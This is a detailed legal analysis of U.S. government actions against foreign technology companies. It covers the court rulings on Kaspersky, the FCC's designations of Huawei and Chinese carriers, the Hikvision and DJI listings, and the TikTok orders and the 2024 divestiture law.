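The claims about personal ties were the easiest to attack, but Duke's decision did not depend on the company's loyalty. She wrote that the danger was what the Russian government could do with the software, through the company or on its own, and that this danger existed whether or not anyone had yet misused the products. She had also seen classified material, but said the unclassified evidence supported her decision.

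Duke invited Kaspersky to respond before the removals began. On November 10 the company sent a long submission arguing that it had no improper ties to Russia, posed no more risk than similar companies, and had been condemned based on anonymous sources. Its lawyers met officials on November 29. On December 6 Duke kept the directive unchanged, relying on about 18 pages of replies to the company's arguments and on a report about Russian law by Peter Maggs, a law professor. Maggs dated his report December 2, which left the company almost no time to answer it.

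Congress passed its own ban before Duke's final decision. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had proposed a government-wide ban in July as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to Judge David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit, in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the House passed the bill on November 14, four days after the company submitted its defense, and the Senate passed it two days later. President Trump signed it on December 12. Starting October 1, 2018, Section 1634 of the new law barred every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed in whole or in part. It had no exception for national security systems or embedded code.

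### Why no court reviewed the department's reasons

On December 18 Kaspersky sued the department under the APA and the Due Process Clause, but it did not challenge the statute. The government replied that Kaspersky lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a favorable ruling would probably cure. It argued that Section 1634 would keep Kaspersky's products out of federal computers even if a judge cancelled the directive. Kaspersky then filed a second suit challenging the statute on February 12, 2018.

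Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both suits that May. Kaspersky had argued that without the directive it would at least regain the right to sell to agencies until October 1. She called this right worthless because no agency would buy, test and install a product that it would have to remove within months. Kaspersky also claimed harm to its reputation, but overturning the directive would not have repaired that harm because Congress had made the same finding about its products as the department had. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company lacked standing to challenge the directive.

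The APA claim would probably have failed even if Kaspersky had challenged the statute in its original complaint. Once the courts upheld Section 1634, a ruling on the directive could have no practical effect. The courts could have reviewed the department's evidence only if they had struck down the statute.

No judge therefore decided whether the department could rely on what Kaspersky called "uncorroborated and often anonymously sourced media reports" (quoted in ITPro, *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*). The company would have had a harder case than Xiaomi anyway, because Homeland Security had explained how the danger would arise, answered contrary arguments and considered another remedy. The department's points about software access and Russian law did not depend on anonymous sources, and the law required only a reasonable suspicion of risk.

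### Prevention or punishment

The company's remaining claim was that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder. In England, such bills were acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. The Constitution bans them, and American courts have long applied the ban to lesser penalties, including banishment, confiscation of property and exclusion from a profession. In the 1940s, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion.

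The government conceded that Section 1634 singled out Kaspersky. It also did not dispute that the constitutional ban on bills of attainder protects companies, which the D.C. Circuit has assumed without deciding. The remaining question was whether the law punished Kaspersky. To decide this, judges ask whether a law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, whether it resembles past punishments, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

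The functional test, which asks about the law's purpose, usually matters most. A judge identifies that purpose and weighs it against the burden the law imposes. The two don't have to match exactly, because Congress does not have to choose the mildest remedy. The law fails if the burden is so excessive that the stated purpose cannot be the real one.

Courts have not settled how closely a law's burden must fit its purpose. Ordinary economic laws survive if a judge can imagine any legitimate purpose for them, but here the purpose must be the one Congress actually had. Some earlier D.C. Circuit opinions required a "rational connection" between burden and purpose, while others required a "clear and convincing" purpose. Tatel did not choose between them because he thought Section 1634 easily met the stricter test. Congress had heard experts warn that Russia could enter federal systems through Kaspersky's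 products, with or without the company's help. It had removed the products from the government's computers and left everyone else free to buy them.

### Kaspersky's arguments and the court's replies

Kaspersky Lab (2018) stressed in its complaint that, by Homeland Security officials' own account, no conclusive evidence showed it had ever helped anyone breach a government system. Tatel answered that Congress may act on a threat before it causes provable harm, because an intrusion could be so serious. The argument also weakened the company's own case, since a legislature that punishes usually declares somebody guilty. By insisting that Congress had found no wrongdoing, Kaspersky made the ban look more like a precaution.

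The company also proposed milder measures. One was debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor, which gives the contractor a hearing. But debarment covers only future contracts, so agencies could have kept the software they already had. Another was an expiry date on the ban, which would have let the risk return.

Kaspersky argued more persuasively that Congress could have let agencies use its products if the company stopped operating in Russia. Tatel replied that this would merely replace one burden with another. That does not fully answer the argument, since a company would usually prefer a burdensome way to escape a restriction to none at all. The D.C. Circuit had upheld restrictions on the regional Bell telephone companies in the 1990s partly because those laws gave the companies ways to escape them, and Tatel admitted that Section 1634 did not. (The 2024 TikTok statute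 did, since the app could stay if its Chinese owner sold it.) Congress might reasonably have doubted that leaving Russia would end the founder's and his engineers' ties to the country, but Tatel did not rely on that point.

Kaspersky also asked why Congress had named it alone when many security firms did business in Russia. Tatel replied that the experts had warned about Kaspersky and not the others. This is partly circular, because Congress had called several of the hearings to discuss Kaspersky. Kollar-Kotelly had a firmer basis, a finding in the department's record that no other security vendor had the same combination of characteristics. Both judges cited a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could single out Richard Nixon in a law about presidential papers because only his needed urgent attention. Section 1634 also ordered a wider review of how agencies remove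 suspect products, which suggested that Congress was dealing with the most pressing case first.

Kaspersky then compared itself to the people in the historical cases, whom legislatures had marked as disloyal. Tatel rejected the comparison because a company is not a person. People branded as traitors, and their families, may suffer from losing their neighbors' respect. A company's reputation is a business asset, which is why a company suing for libel can recover only lost profits. Congress also had not excluded Kaspersky from its profession, since the company could still sell antivirus software to customers outside the federal government. Tatel described the ban as a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere.

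That description fits $54,000 of licenses better than it fits the law's wider effect. When Congress says that an antivirus product is unsafe for federal use, private customers are likely to conclude the same. Tatel accepted that the financial and reputational harm might be serious, but held that severity alone does not turn a precaution into a punishment. He left open whether a law could brand a company so harshly that it would count as punishment.

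Kaspersky's only evidence that Congress intended to punish it was Senator Shaheen's public statements, including one that the case against the company was "overwhelming". The judges read them as calls to close a security gap, and held that one senator's words could not prove the motive of Congress. Kollar-Kotelly added that the ban forced agencies to find and remove software at their own expense, while a Congress that wanted to punish Kaspersky could have stopped future purchases for much less.

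### What changed when Congress acted

After Congress wrote the designation into a statute, the government no longer had to defend the department's evidence, and Congress did not have to give reasons or hear the company's reply. Tatel used the hearings to establish what lawmakers had been told, without deciding whether it was true. The company lost on a motion to dismiss, before either side had to prove anything, so it could never test the claims about its founder in court.

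A company in this position needs allies in Congress as well as good lawyers. Even if Kaspersky had won an early injunction against the directive, it would have gained only the months before the statutory ban took effect on October 1. Few companies will face a ban from Congress this quickly, though. Shaheen had bipartisan support and could attach hers to the annual defense bill. Tatel's reasoning also depended on how little Congress had prohibited. A statute that closed the whole American market to a company would impose a much heavier burden, and a court would have to weigh that burden anew.

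### The nationwide sales ban of 2024

In June 2024 the Commerce Department closed the American market to Kaspersky's antivirus software. The ban on bills of attainder restrains legislatures, so it does not apply to the department. The department used Executive Order 13873, which President Trump had issued in 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order covers information and communications technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". These adversaries include Russia and China, according to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*. The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit transactions that pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security, or allow them on conditions.

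This was the department's first ban under those rules, and it took almost three years to prepare. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in 2022, sent it a provisional decision in October 2023 and received its written defense in January 2024.

Officials repeated their 2017 concerns about software access and Russian law, and added that other firms built Kaspersky's code into products whose users might not know it was there. The company did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. It offered to change its U.S. staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. Officials replied that employees in Russia would still have access, and that the company's leaders could change its data policies at will. They also said Kaspersky could do harm without planting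 malware, by telling Russian hackers which devices had which weaknesses. Their detailed assessment of the company's offers is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether a milder remedy would have worked.

The ban stopped new sales on July 20, 2024, and software updates on September 29. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so in practice existing customers had to switch too. In *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised not to penalize anyone who kept using Kaspersky's software. The bureau also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List. The Treasury sanctioned 12 of the company's officers and directors, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Issues First-Ever Ban on Information and Communications Technology and Services Transactions* (2024).

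Kaspersky does not appear to have challenged the sales ban in court. Commerce had given the company notice, heard its defense and considered alternatives, and Kaspersky had conceded that it was subject to Russian law. Even if Kaspersky had won, it would have remained on the Entity List, which Congress has shielded from most lawsuits. According to LexBlog, Kaspersky announced that it would begin closing its U.S. operations on July 20 because the business was no longer viable.

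## Huawei and the Chinese telephone carriers: designations by an independent regulator

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency that regulates the country's telephone, radio and internet networks, has long prepared its cases as slowly as the Commerce Department prepared its case against Kaspersky. It usually publishes a proposal, collects written arguments and answers them in a long order. Between 2019 and 2022 it used such proceedings against Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, and several telephone carriers owned by the Chinese state. Appeals courts upheld its rule on Huawei and its revocation of the carriers' licenses.

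### The subsidy rule

Each year the FCC distributes about $8 billion to bring affordable telephone and internet service to rural areas, schools, libraries and poor households. Some rural carriers that relied on this money ran their networks on low-cost Huawei equipment. According to Judge Duncan (2021), in *Huawei Technologies USA, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission*, the House intelligence committee had warned in 2012 against trusting Huawei to be free of foreign state influence. In April 2018 the FCC proposed barring carriers from spending the subsidies on suppliers that threatened national security, and it adopted the rule in November 2019.

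The rule created a two-stage procedure. The FCC's homeland security bureau issues an initial designation, and the company has 30 days to answer it in writing. If the company objects, the designation takes effect only when the bureau makes it final. The FCC relied on public and classified material to initially designate Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE, in the same order that adopted the rule. The bureau made Huawei's designation final in June 2020. Huawei appealed to the full Commission, which affirmed the bureau's decision that December, more than a year after the initial designation.

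### Huawei's case in the Fifth Circuit

Huawei challenged the order in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On June 18, 2021, the court dismissed Huawei's claims about the initial designation, because that was only a proposal, and reviewed the rule alone. Huawei had filed a separate petition against the final designation in February, which the court put on hold (Huawei, 2021). The court therefore did not rule in June on whether the evidence against Huawei was good enough, which was the question that decided Xiaomi's case.

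The court was most troubled by Huawei's claim that the FCC had no power to judge national security. Duncan wrote that the judges would have set the rule aside if the FCC had been acting as "a sort of junior-varsity" State Department. But the law that created the FCC lists national defense among its purposes and lets the agency make rules in the "public interest". It also directs the FCC to use the subsidies to promote "quality services". Huawei argued that this phrase referred to technical performance, such as speed and call clarity. The court found it broad enough to include security, and noted that the FCC had for decades weighed security when licensing foreign carriers, with advice from defense and law enforcement agencies.

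Huawei also pointed to a law Congress passed in March 2020, a few months after the rule, which lets the FCC withhold subsidies for dangerous equipment but leaves other bodies to determine what is dangerous. Huawei argued that Congress would not have left this to others if it had already trusted the FCC to make such findings. The court replied that the FCC drew on the same kinds of sources under its own rule. In December 2020, Congress had also used the FCC's definition to decide which carriers it would reimburse for replacing equipment. Neither statute is strong evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and the court needed only to find that the FCC's reading was reasonable.

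The court only had to find the FCC's reading of the statute reasonable, because *Chevron* was still in force. A court deciding the question today would have to ask whether that reading was the best one, and "quality services" would be a weak basis for a power to blacklist companies. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so the ruling stands.

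The second group of claims was that the FCC had acted arbitrarily. Several commenters had proposed banning only risky equipment, such as switches, or testing products before carriers installed them. The FCC answered that a hostile government could hide a weakness in any product, that testing would do little against deliberate sabotage, and that a ban on whole companies would be easier to obey and enforce. The court thought the FCC had the better argument, "if just barely", on whether it had properly considered a narrower ban.

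The judges agreed with Huawei that the FCC had failed to address the objection that Huawei's competitors also build equipment in China or buy parts there. The FCC had replied that Huawei and ZTE posed a "unique" threat. The judges excused the omission because the comments did not show that a ban on particular equipment would work any better. They found the FCC's discussion of alternatives sufficient, though some of it was in footnotes, whereas the agency in *State Farm* lost because it had not discussed an obvious alternative.

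### The cost study

Huawei had a stronger objection to the FCC's estimate of the rule's cost. Officials took the median of what seven carriers said they would pay to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, then reduced it by 10 to 20 percent because they assumed that carriers with high costs were the most likely to write in. They multiplied the result by the number of affected carriers and arrived at a total between $160 million and $960 million.

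The FCC had no comparable estimate of the benefits, so it calculated how large they would have to be to outweigh the costs. Preventing a disruption of 0.005 percent to a $20.5 trillion economy would save more than $960 million. Officials thought a saving of that size was likely because malicious cyber activity had cost the country at least $57 billion in 2016.

This calculation shows how small the rule's benefits could be and still cover its cost, but not that removing Huawei equipment from small rural networks would produce those benefits. The court conceded that the FCC had no hard evidence of the benefits, but held that an agency need not quantify benefits such as military readiness and lives saved. It relied on *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, decided that April, in which the Supreme Court said that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own statistical studies.

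On costs, Huawei said the FCC had ignored the effect of losing a cheap competitor and the risk that some carriers would go out of business. The court found that the FCC had discussed most of these points elsewhere in the order. The FCC had noted that no carrier had submitted the financial records needed to prove that it could not survive, and had offered waivers to those in exceptional difficulty.

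### Whether the process was fair

Huawei's last main argument was that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before the initial designation. The court answered that the initial designation was the notice that began the hearing, and that the only possible harm at that stage was to Huawei's reputation, which was not enough for a due process claim. Huawei also complained that the FCC had not announced this procedure in its 2018 proposal, but the FCC had added notice and a hearing in response to Huawei's own objection that the proposal lacked them.

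The judges also rejected the complaint that "national security threat" was too vague. An agency may start with a broad standard and define it case by case, as long as it explains each decision.

Huawei had already lost another suit, over a provision in the defense bill for 2019 that barred federal agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with companies that used it. In February 2020, Judge Amos Mazzant, in Texas, ruled for the government in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States*, holding that the ban was not a bill of attainder. Kaspersky had lost on the same claim.

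### China Telecom's broken promises

A carrier needs the FCC's authorization to operate telephone lines in the United States. China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, relied on international authorizations dating from 2001. These authorizations came to depend on a 2007 letter in which the company promised the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that it would protect American customers' records.

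In April 2020 several agencies, including the Justice Department, recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorizations. The FCC asked the company to show why it should not revoke them. China Telecom responded with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, then with 62 more pages after the FCC opened full proceedings that December. The FCC revoked the authorizations in the fall of 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its order the following year.

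In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Edwards (2022) based much of the opinion on facts that the company did not dispute on appeal. The Chinese government ultimately owned the company. Its parent had set up Communist Party organizations to advise the board, and Chinese law required such companies to cooperate with state inspections of their networks. The company could collect call records, read unencrypted traffic and reroute American communications through China.

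China Telecom called the danger "mere speculation", since the FCC had not shown that the company had ever done any of this for Beijing. Edwards replied that the FCC need not wait for a risk to materialize, and pointed to recent indictments of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers. The indictments concerned other people, so they are evidence of the Chinese government's intentions, not the company's conduct. Together with the company's state ownership and technical access, they were enough for the court. The Pentagon had neither state ownership nor technical access to cite against Xiaomi.

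The FCC also relied on the company's broken promises, which the court held would have justified revocation by themselves. The company had stored some American records abroad in 2013 and 2014 and told the government only in 2016. Its affiliates in China could still reach American records through a shared database in 2021. It had also failed to tell the agencies about two applications to the FCC, although the 2007 letter required it to.

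China Telecom wanted the government to hand over evidence and a neutral judge to hold a live hearing. Courts decide such requests by weighing what the company could lose, how much the extra procedure would reduce the chance of a mistake, and the burden on the government. Edwards accepted that the authorizations were valuable, but the company could not identify anything it could have done at a live hearing but not in writing. Cross-examination helps when the outcome depends on whether a witness is telling the truth, whereas here the two sides disagreed about what the facts meant.

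The government also had classified surveillance evidence. FCC (2021) described it as further support for its findings but not necessary to them, and the court did not rely on it. The judges read it in private to check for anything that might help the company and found nothing. This kind of review gives some protection against the government withholding favorable evidence, though it does not replace review by a lawyer who knows the company's business.

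### Pacific Networks, ComNet and the lesser remedies

In March 2022 the FCC revoked the authorizations of two smaller carriers under Chinese state control. Pacific Networks sold networking services to businesses, and its subsidiary ComNet sold international calling cards. *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Judge Katsas, 2023) upheld the decision in ten pages. The FCC had explained in 62 pages how the carriers' ownership gave China access to their records and how much those records revealed, including whom ComNet's customers called, when and how often. The court added that China had used this kind of personal information to recruit spies.

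The other agencies' support was weaker in this case because they had not recommended revocation. But the FCC had given them only a month to answer a set of specific questions, and they had warned of risks like those that led the FCC to refuse a license to another state-owned carrier, China Mobile, in 2019. The FCC then asked the two companies for full written arguments before deciding. Katsas held that nothing required the FCC to consult other agencies at all.

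The carriers' own answers hurt their case considerably. The FCC had asked them to identify the senior managers of every company that held at least a tenth of Pacific Networks, directly or indirectly. The carriers named only those of its immediate parent and submitted an ownership chart that left out the Chinese government. They said they operated independently of their foreign affiliates, although one affiliate managed access to their American customer records. ComNet had also told Senate investigators that it controlled all access to its American data, but the FCC had evidence that China could access the data.

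The carriers objected that the FCC had punished misstatements in earlier cases with fines. The court answered that those cases had involved no security risk. The misstatements also undermined the carriers' request for a milder remedy, such as an agreement with the government on how to protect the data. The FCC explained that it could not fully monitor such an agreement and would have to rely on companies that had already misled it. It added that inspections cannot reliably detect evasion by a foreign state. That second reason would apply equally to an honest state-owned carrier, which would have had a better argument for a milder remedy but probably would not have obtained one.

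China Telecom had also argued unsuccessfully that the APA entitled it to a chance to correct its faults. Yet it appeared to concede that it could not satisfy the government, whose policy toward China had changed. Changing a company's ownership is harder than moving its records to another server.

The long proceedings helped the FCC because it questioned the carriers before deciding. It could check their answers and use them against the carriers, and it learned which facts they would not contest. The Pentagon did not question Xiaomi before listing it, so it learned only in court that hundreds of other people had received the founder's award.

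Another Chinese carrier, China Unicom (Americas), lost in the Ninth Circuit in December 2024. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC*, Judge Collins wrote the majority opinion upholding the FCC's revocation of its authorization, and Judge Bea dissented. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* six months earlier, so the FCC won without that deference.

### The covered list in court

The March 2020 law that Huawei had cited also required the FCC to publish a list, known as the Covered List, of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC must list whatever equipment a national security agency, a qualified interagency body, the Commerce Department or Congress has found to pose such a risk, and does not make that finding itself. At first a listing only blocked subsidies. In November 2021 Congress also barred the FCC from approving listed equipment. Most electronic devices need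 FCC approval before sale, so a listed company can no longer bring new models to the American market.

Two Chinese makers of security cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, challenged this ban. Congress had named their products in the 2019 defense bill, but only for certain uses, including the protection of "critical infrastructure". In April 2024, Judge Pan (2024) held in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that the companies could no longer dispute their place on the list, because Congress had known they were on it when it passed the 2021 law and had thereby approved it. As with Kaspersky, an act of Congress prevented a challenge to the original listing.

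The court left the government's security judgment in place, but the companies won on the scope of the ban, which depended on the meaning of the statutory term "critical infrastructure." The FCC had defined the term to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, including agriculture and commercial facilities, or to 55 national functions. Under that definition, almost any shop's camera might qualify. The court found this too broad and, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Instructs FCC to Amend Definition of 'Critical Infrastructure' in Equipment Authorization* (2024), told the FCC to amend it.

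In October 2025 the FCC went further, voting 3–0 to block devices containing parts from listed companies and to let itself ban equipment it had already approved, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Hikvision sued that December, arguing that Congress had given the FCC no power to take approved equipment off the market, according to Dreid (2026), in *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*. The D.C. Circuit has since heard the case, and the judges did not seem persuaded, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. Meanwhile the FCC (2026) prohibited the import and marketing of older listed equipment, but let people keep using what they had already bought.

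The FCC has also begun to list products by where they are made, adding foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made routers in March 2026. The drone notice also covered communications and video equipment from DJI, which was already fighting a separate Pentagon listing. DJI (2026) petitioned the Ninth Circuit in February. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and DJI opposed that request in April (*Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). This case and Hikvision's second one both appear to be undecided. The FCC's security bureau announced the drone and router listings in public notices, without the rounds of questions and answers that the carriers had received. A court that reviews these listings may therefore have to look for the reasons in the files of the agencies whose findings the FCC adopted.

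## TikTok: from an order blocked in court to a law upheld

The federal government tried twice to end Chinese control of the short-video app TikTok, making much the same security argument each time. In 2020 the Commerce Department used emergency powers, and two federal judges blocked the attempt. In 2024 Congress passed a statute, which the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court upheld. Even so, TikTok was offline for less than a day, because President Trump, who had issued the 2020 order, chose not to enforce the 2024 law.

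### The 2020 order

TikTok, whose owner ByteDance is based in Beijing, had more than 100 million American users in August 2020. On August 6 President Trump declared the app a threat, relying on the 2019 emergency order that Commerce later used against Kaspersky. He said the Chinese Communist Party could obtain users' location and browsing data and use it to track federal employees or blackmail people, and could also censor videos or spread disinformation. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 45 days to list the dealings with ByteDance that would become illegal. On August 14 he separately ordered ByteDance, under the foreign investment law, to sell TikTok's American business by November 12.

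Secretary Wilbur Ross published his list of prohibited transactions on September 18. It would have barred app stores from offering TikTok or its updates from September 27. From November 12, it would have barred American companies from hosting the app, speeding up delivery of its videos, connecting their networks directly to TikTok's or using its code in other software. The rules applied only to businesses, so Americans could still have used TikTok legally, but the app would have stopped working.

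The Commerce Secretary's staff had written a 25-page memorandum on TikTok, compared with the Pentagon's two pages on Xiaomi. They reported that ByteDance had signed a cooperation agreement with a Chinese security agency, and that more than 130 party committee members held management posts at the company. Chinese law could compel ByteDance to help with intelligence work. They also noted that TikTok kept a backup of its American data in Singapore with Alibaba, another Chinese company. Most of their evidence about propaganda concerned Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of the app, where more than 500 government agencies, party organizations and official media outlets had accounts.

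### What emergency powers do not cover

TikTok and ByteDance sued on the day Ross published the list. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. He found that exceptions in the emergency powers law probably covered the app, so he did not decide whether TikTok was dangerous.

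When Congress passed that law in 1977, it denied the President authority to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. In 1988 it also exempted the import and export of "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended that exemption to any format or medium.

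The government's lawyers replied that Ross had restricted only dealings between businesses. Nichols answered that the rules were meant to reduce the number of Americans on TikTok to zero, and so at least indirectly regulated their videos and messages. The lawyers also argued that posts were not protected as personal communications because every post has value to TikTok. Nichols pointed out that a letter also has some value to the mail carrier, so their reading would leave almost no personal communication protected.

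The government's better argument was that Congress surely had not meant to bar a President from blocking a foreign government's dominance of the country's data services. Nichols conceded that there was "something to this argument". The lawmakers of 1994 were thinking of compact discs and news wires, which do not collect users' contact lists. But a foreign power could exploit a news wire too, and because the lawmakers had worded the exception broadly, only Congress could narrow it.

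Nichols found "ample evidence" that China was a threat, but called the specific evidence about TikTok "less substantial". He weighed this evidence against the harm to TikTok, which had been adding 424,000 American users a day and would probably not win back those who left. He postponed a decision on the November rules.

Nichols blocked those as well in his second opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, on December 7. He explained that the government's purpose distinguishes an indirect regulation, which the law forbids, from an incidental burden, which it allows. For example, the government might be able to close the New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but it could not use emergency powers to cut off the paper's ink in order to keep out Russian propaganda.

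Nichols determined the rules' purpose from the President's order and the memorandum Ross had relied on, and gave little weight to the government's lawyers' later claim that the rules did not indirectly regulate anything, even data. Ross's staff had named stopping propaganda as a goal, and had included "text, images, video, and audio", which make up TikTok posts, among the data they wanted to keep from China. This broad description of the danger brought the rules within the exceptions. Nichols left open the possibility that the government might act lawfully if it pursued different goals.

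### The alternative that Ross ignored

Nichols also found that Ross had probably acted arbitrarily and capriciously. The government argued that courts could not review the question, because Congress had reserved oversight of emergencies to itself. Nichols replied that TikTok was challenging how Ross had reached his decision, not the declaration of an emergency.

The staff had recommended the ban, reasoning that nothing short of "a complete divestiture" could reduce the risk enough. ByteDance was then negotiating a sale. Yet Ross did not make the November rules depend on the talks failing, and the government's lawyers admitted that the rules would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold. They pointed out that Ross did not run the talks, but Nichols answered that Ross could still have waited for the outcome.

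TikTok also proposed that the American company Oracle host its U.S. data. Ross seems not to have considered this either, but Nichols doubted that he had to, since it was unclear whether the arrangement would fully meet the government's concerns. The remaining defect was narrow, and Ross could have fixed it with one sentence making the ban conditional on a failed sale. The exceptions in the emergency powers law were the larger obstacle because Ross could not have overcome them with a better explanation.

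### The creators and the WeChat users

Three TikTok creators had already won a broader ruling in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them emergency relief in September but blocked the whole list of prohibited transactions on October 30. Like Nichols, she found that the rules probably regulated informational materials indirectly, but she looked at their effect and considered the government's purpose irrelevant. Officials had long defended sanctions that hampered the exchange of publications by calling that effect incidental to trade policy, and Congress had added the 1988 exception to stop this. Her test is harder to evade, since an agency cannot pass it by rewriting its goals, but also harder to limit, because almost any sanction on a media company affects what it publishes. She accepted that some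 effects would be too "tangential" to count, but thought the loss of an app used by 100 million Americans was far more serious than that.

Trump had issued a matching order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app with about 19 million regular American users. Users sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban on September 19, the day before it was due to begin. On the record she had, she was not persuaded that the order violated the exception for personal communications. She relied instead on the First Amendment, finding only that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions", which is enough for an injunction in the western states if the hardship falls heavily on the plaintiffs. Many Chinese speakers had no adequate substitute for the app. One plaintiff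 ran a mental health charity that used WeChat to counsel people, many of them elderly or unable to speak English well. Beeler found "scant little evidence" that banning the app for everyone would address the government's concerns, and suggested barring it from government devices instead. The Justice Department gave her more evidence when it asked her to suspend the injunction during its appeal, but she refused, according to *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* on Eric Goldman's blog.

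No appeals court decided whether Nichols or Beetlestone had used the right test. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, and the government dropped its appeals. ByteDance's separate suit against the order to sell had been on hold since February while the company negotiated a security agreement with the new administration. Officials eventually concluded that ByteDance's proposal would not reduce the risk enough, and the talks stalled.

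### The statute of 2024

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on April 24, 2024. It banned companies from distributing, maintaining or updating in the United States any app that a "foreign adversary" controls. Like the Kaspersky ban, the Act named its target, covering any app that ByteDance or TikTok operated. It also let the President designate other large apps after public notice and a report to Congress.

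The ban was to begin after 270 days, on January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". The President had to determine that the sale ended the adversary's control and left no operational relationship between the American business and its former owner, including any cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified progress toward a sale.

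Congress directed the penalties at TikTok's suppliers. An app store or hosting company could owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed the app through it, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users. Only the Attorney General could sue to collect.

TikTok could no longer use the two arguments that had won in 2020. The exceptions for communications and informational materials limit what a President may do under the emergency powers law, and Congress had now written a separate law without them. TikTok also could not use the APA to argue that Congress had failed to weigh alternatives, as it had argued about Ross. TikTok and a group of creators had to show that the Act was unconstitutional, and they could bring that challenge only in the D.C. Circuit.

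### The D.C. Circuit applies the stricter test

TikTok relied mainly on the First Amendment, an argument Kaspersky had not had. Because TikTok publishes and arranges other people's speech, a law that shuts it down may violate the amendment. Courts apply two main tests to such laws. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to laws aimed at what people say, the government must prove a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

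The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the Act on December 6. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, did not choose between the tests, because he thought the Act passed even the stricter one. He had reason to doubt that the milder test applied because, as Lawfare explained, the Act's wording was neutral about content but the government had justified it partly by the danger that China would manipulate what users saw.

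Ginsburg accepted both of the government's reasons for the law, data collection and covert manipulation. He stressed that Congress had not banned any message, and Courthouse News quoted him as saying that content "could in principle remain unchanged after divestiture". TikTok suggested that the government could instead warn users or answer propaganda with its own speech. Ginsburg called the second idea "naïve", since people cannot discount manipulation they cannot see.

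The law professor Eric Goldman objected in his blog post *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* that disclosure does not cure government censorship. He warned against giving up free speech now to avoid a speculative harm later. His objection has force against the manipulation argument, which is partly about what Americans might come to believe, but much less against the argument about data. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied only intermediate scrutiny.

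### The Supreme Court's narrower ground

The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, heard argument on January 10 and ruled on January 17, two days before the deadline. It upheld the Act without dissent in an unsigned opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices said that, given the haste, they meant to decide no more than they had to.

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then found the Act content-neutral because the Act restricted TikTok based on who controlled it, and TikTok could not have escaped the restriction by changing what it published. The goal of keeping China from collecting users' data was also unrelated to any video's message. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

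If a user let TikTok read their phone's contact list, the app could collect names, photos, job titles and notes about people who had never joined it. The justices noted that China had spent years gathering such information about Americans to support its intelligence work.

TikTok did not seriously dispute what data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it because China had better sources. The government did not show that China had ever used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, the same gap in the evidence that Nichols had noticed in 2020. The justices held that the government did not have to show this. They gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and found it reasonable to infer that China might use ByteDance in this way.

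TikTok again proposed alternatives, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the unfinished security agreement. Ross had lost in 2020 partly because he ignored one obvious alternative, but under intermediate scrutiny a law can stand even if a judge can think of a milder one. Congress also had a stronger case than Ross on the facts. It had made the ban conditional on a failed sale, a step Ross had left out, and officials had spent two years negotiating over the agreement TikTok preferred. The government said ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train its algorithm, and that outsiders would struggle to monitor any promise it made.

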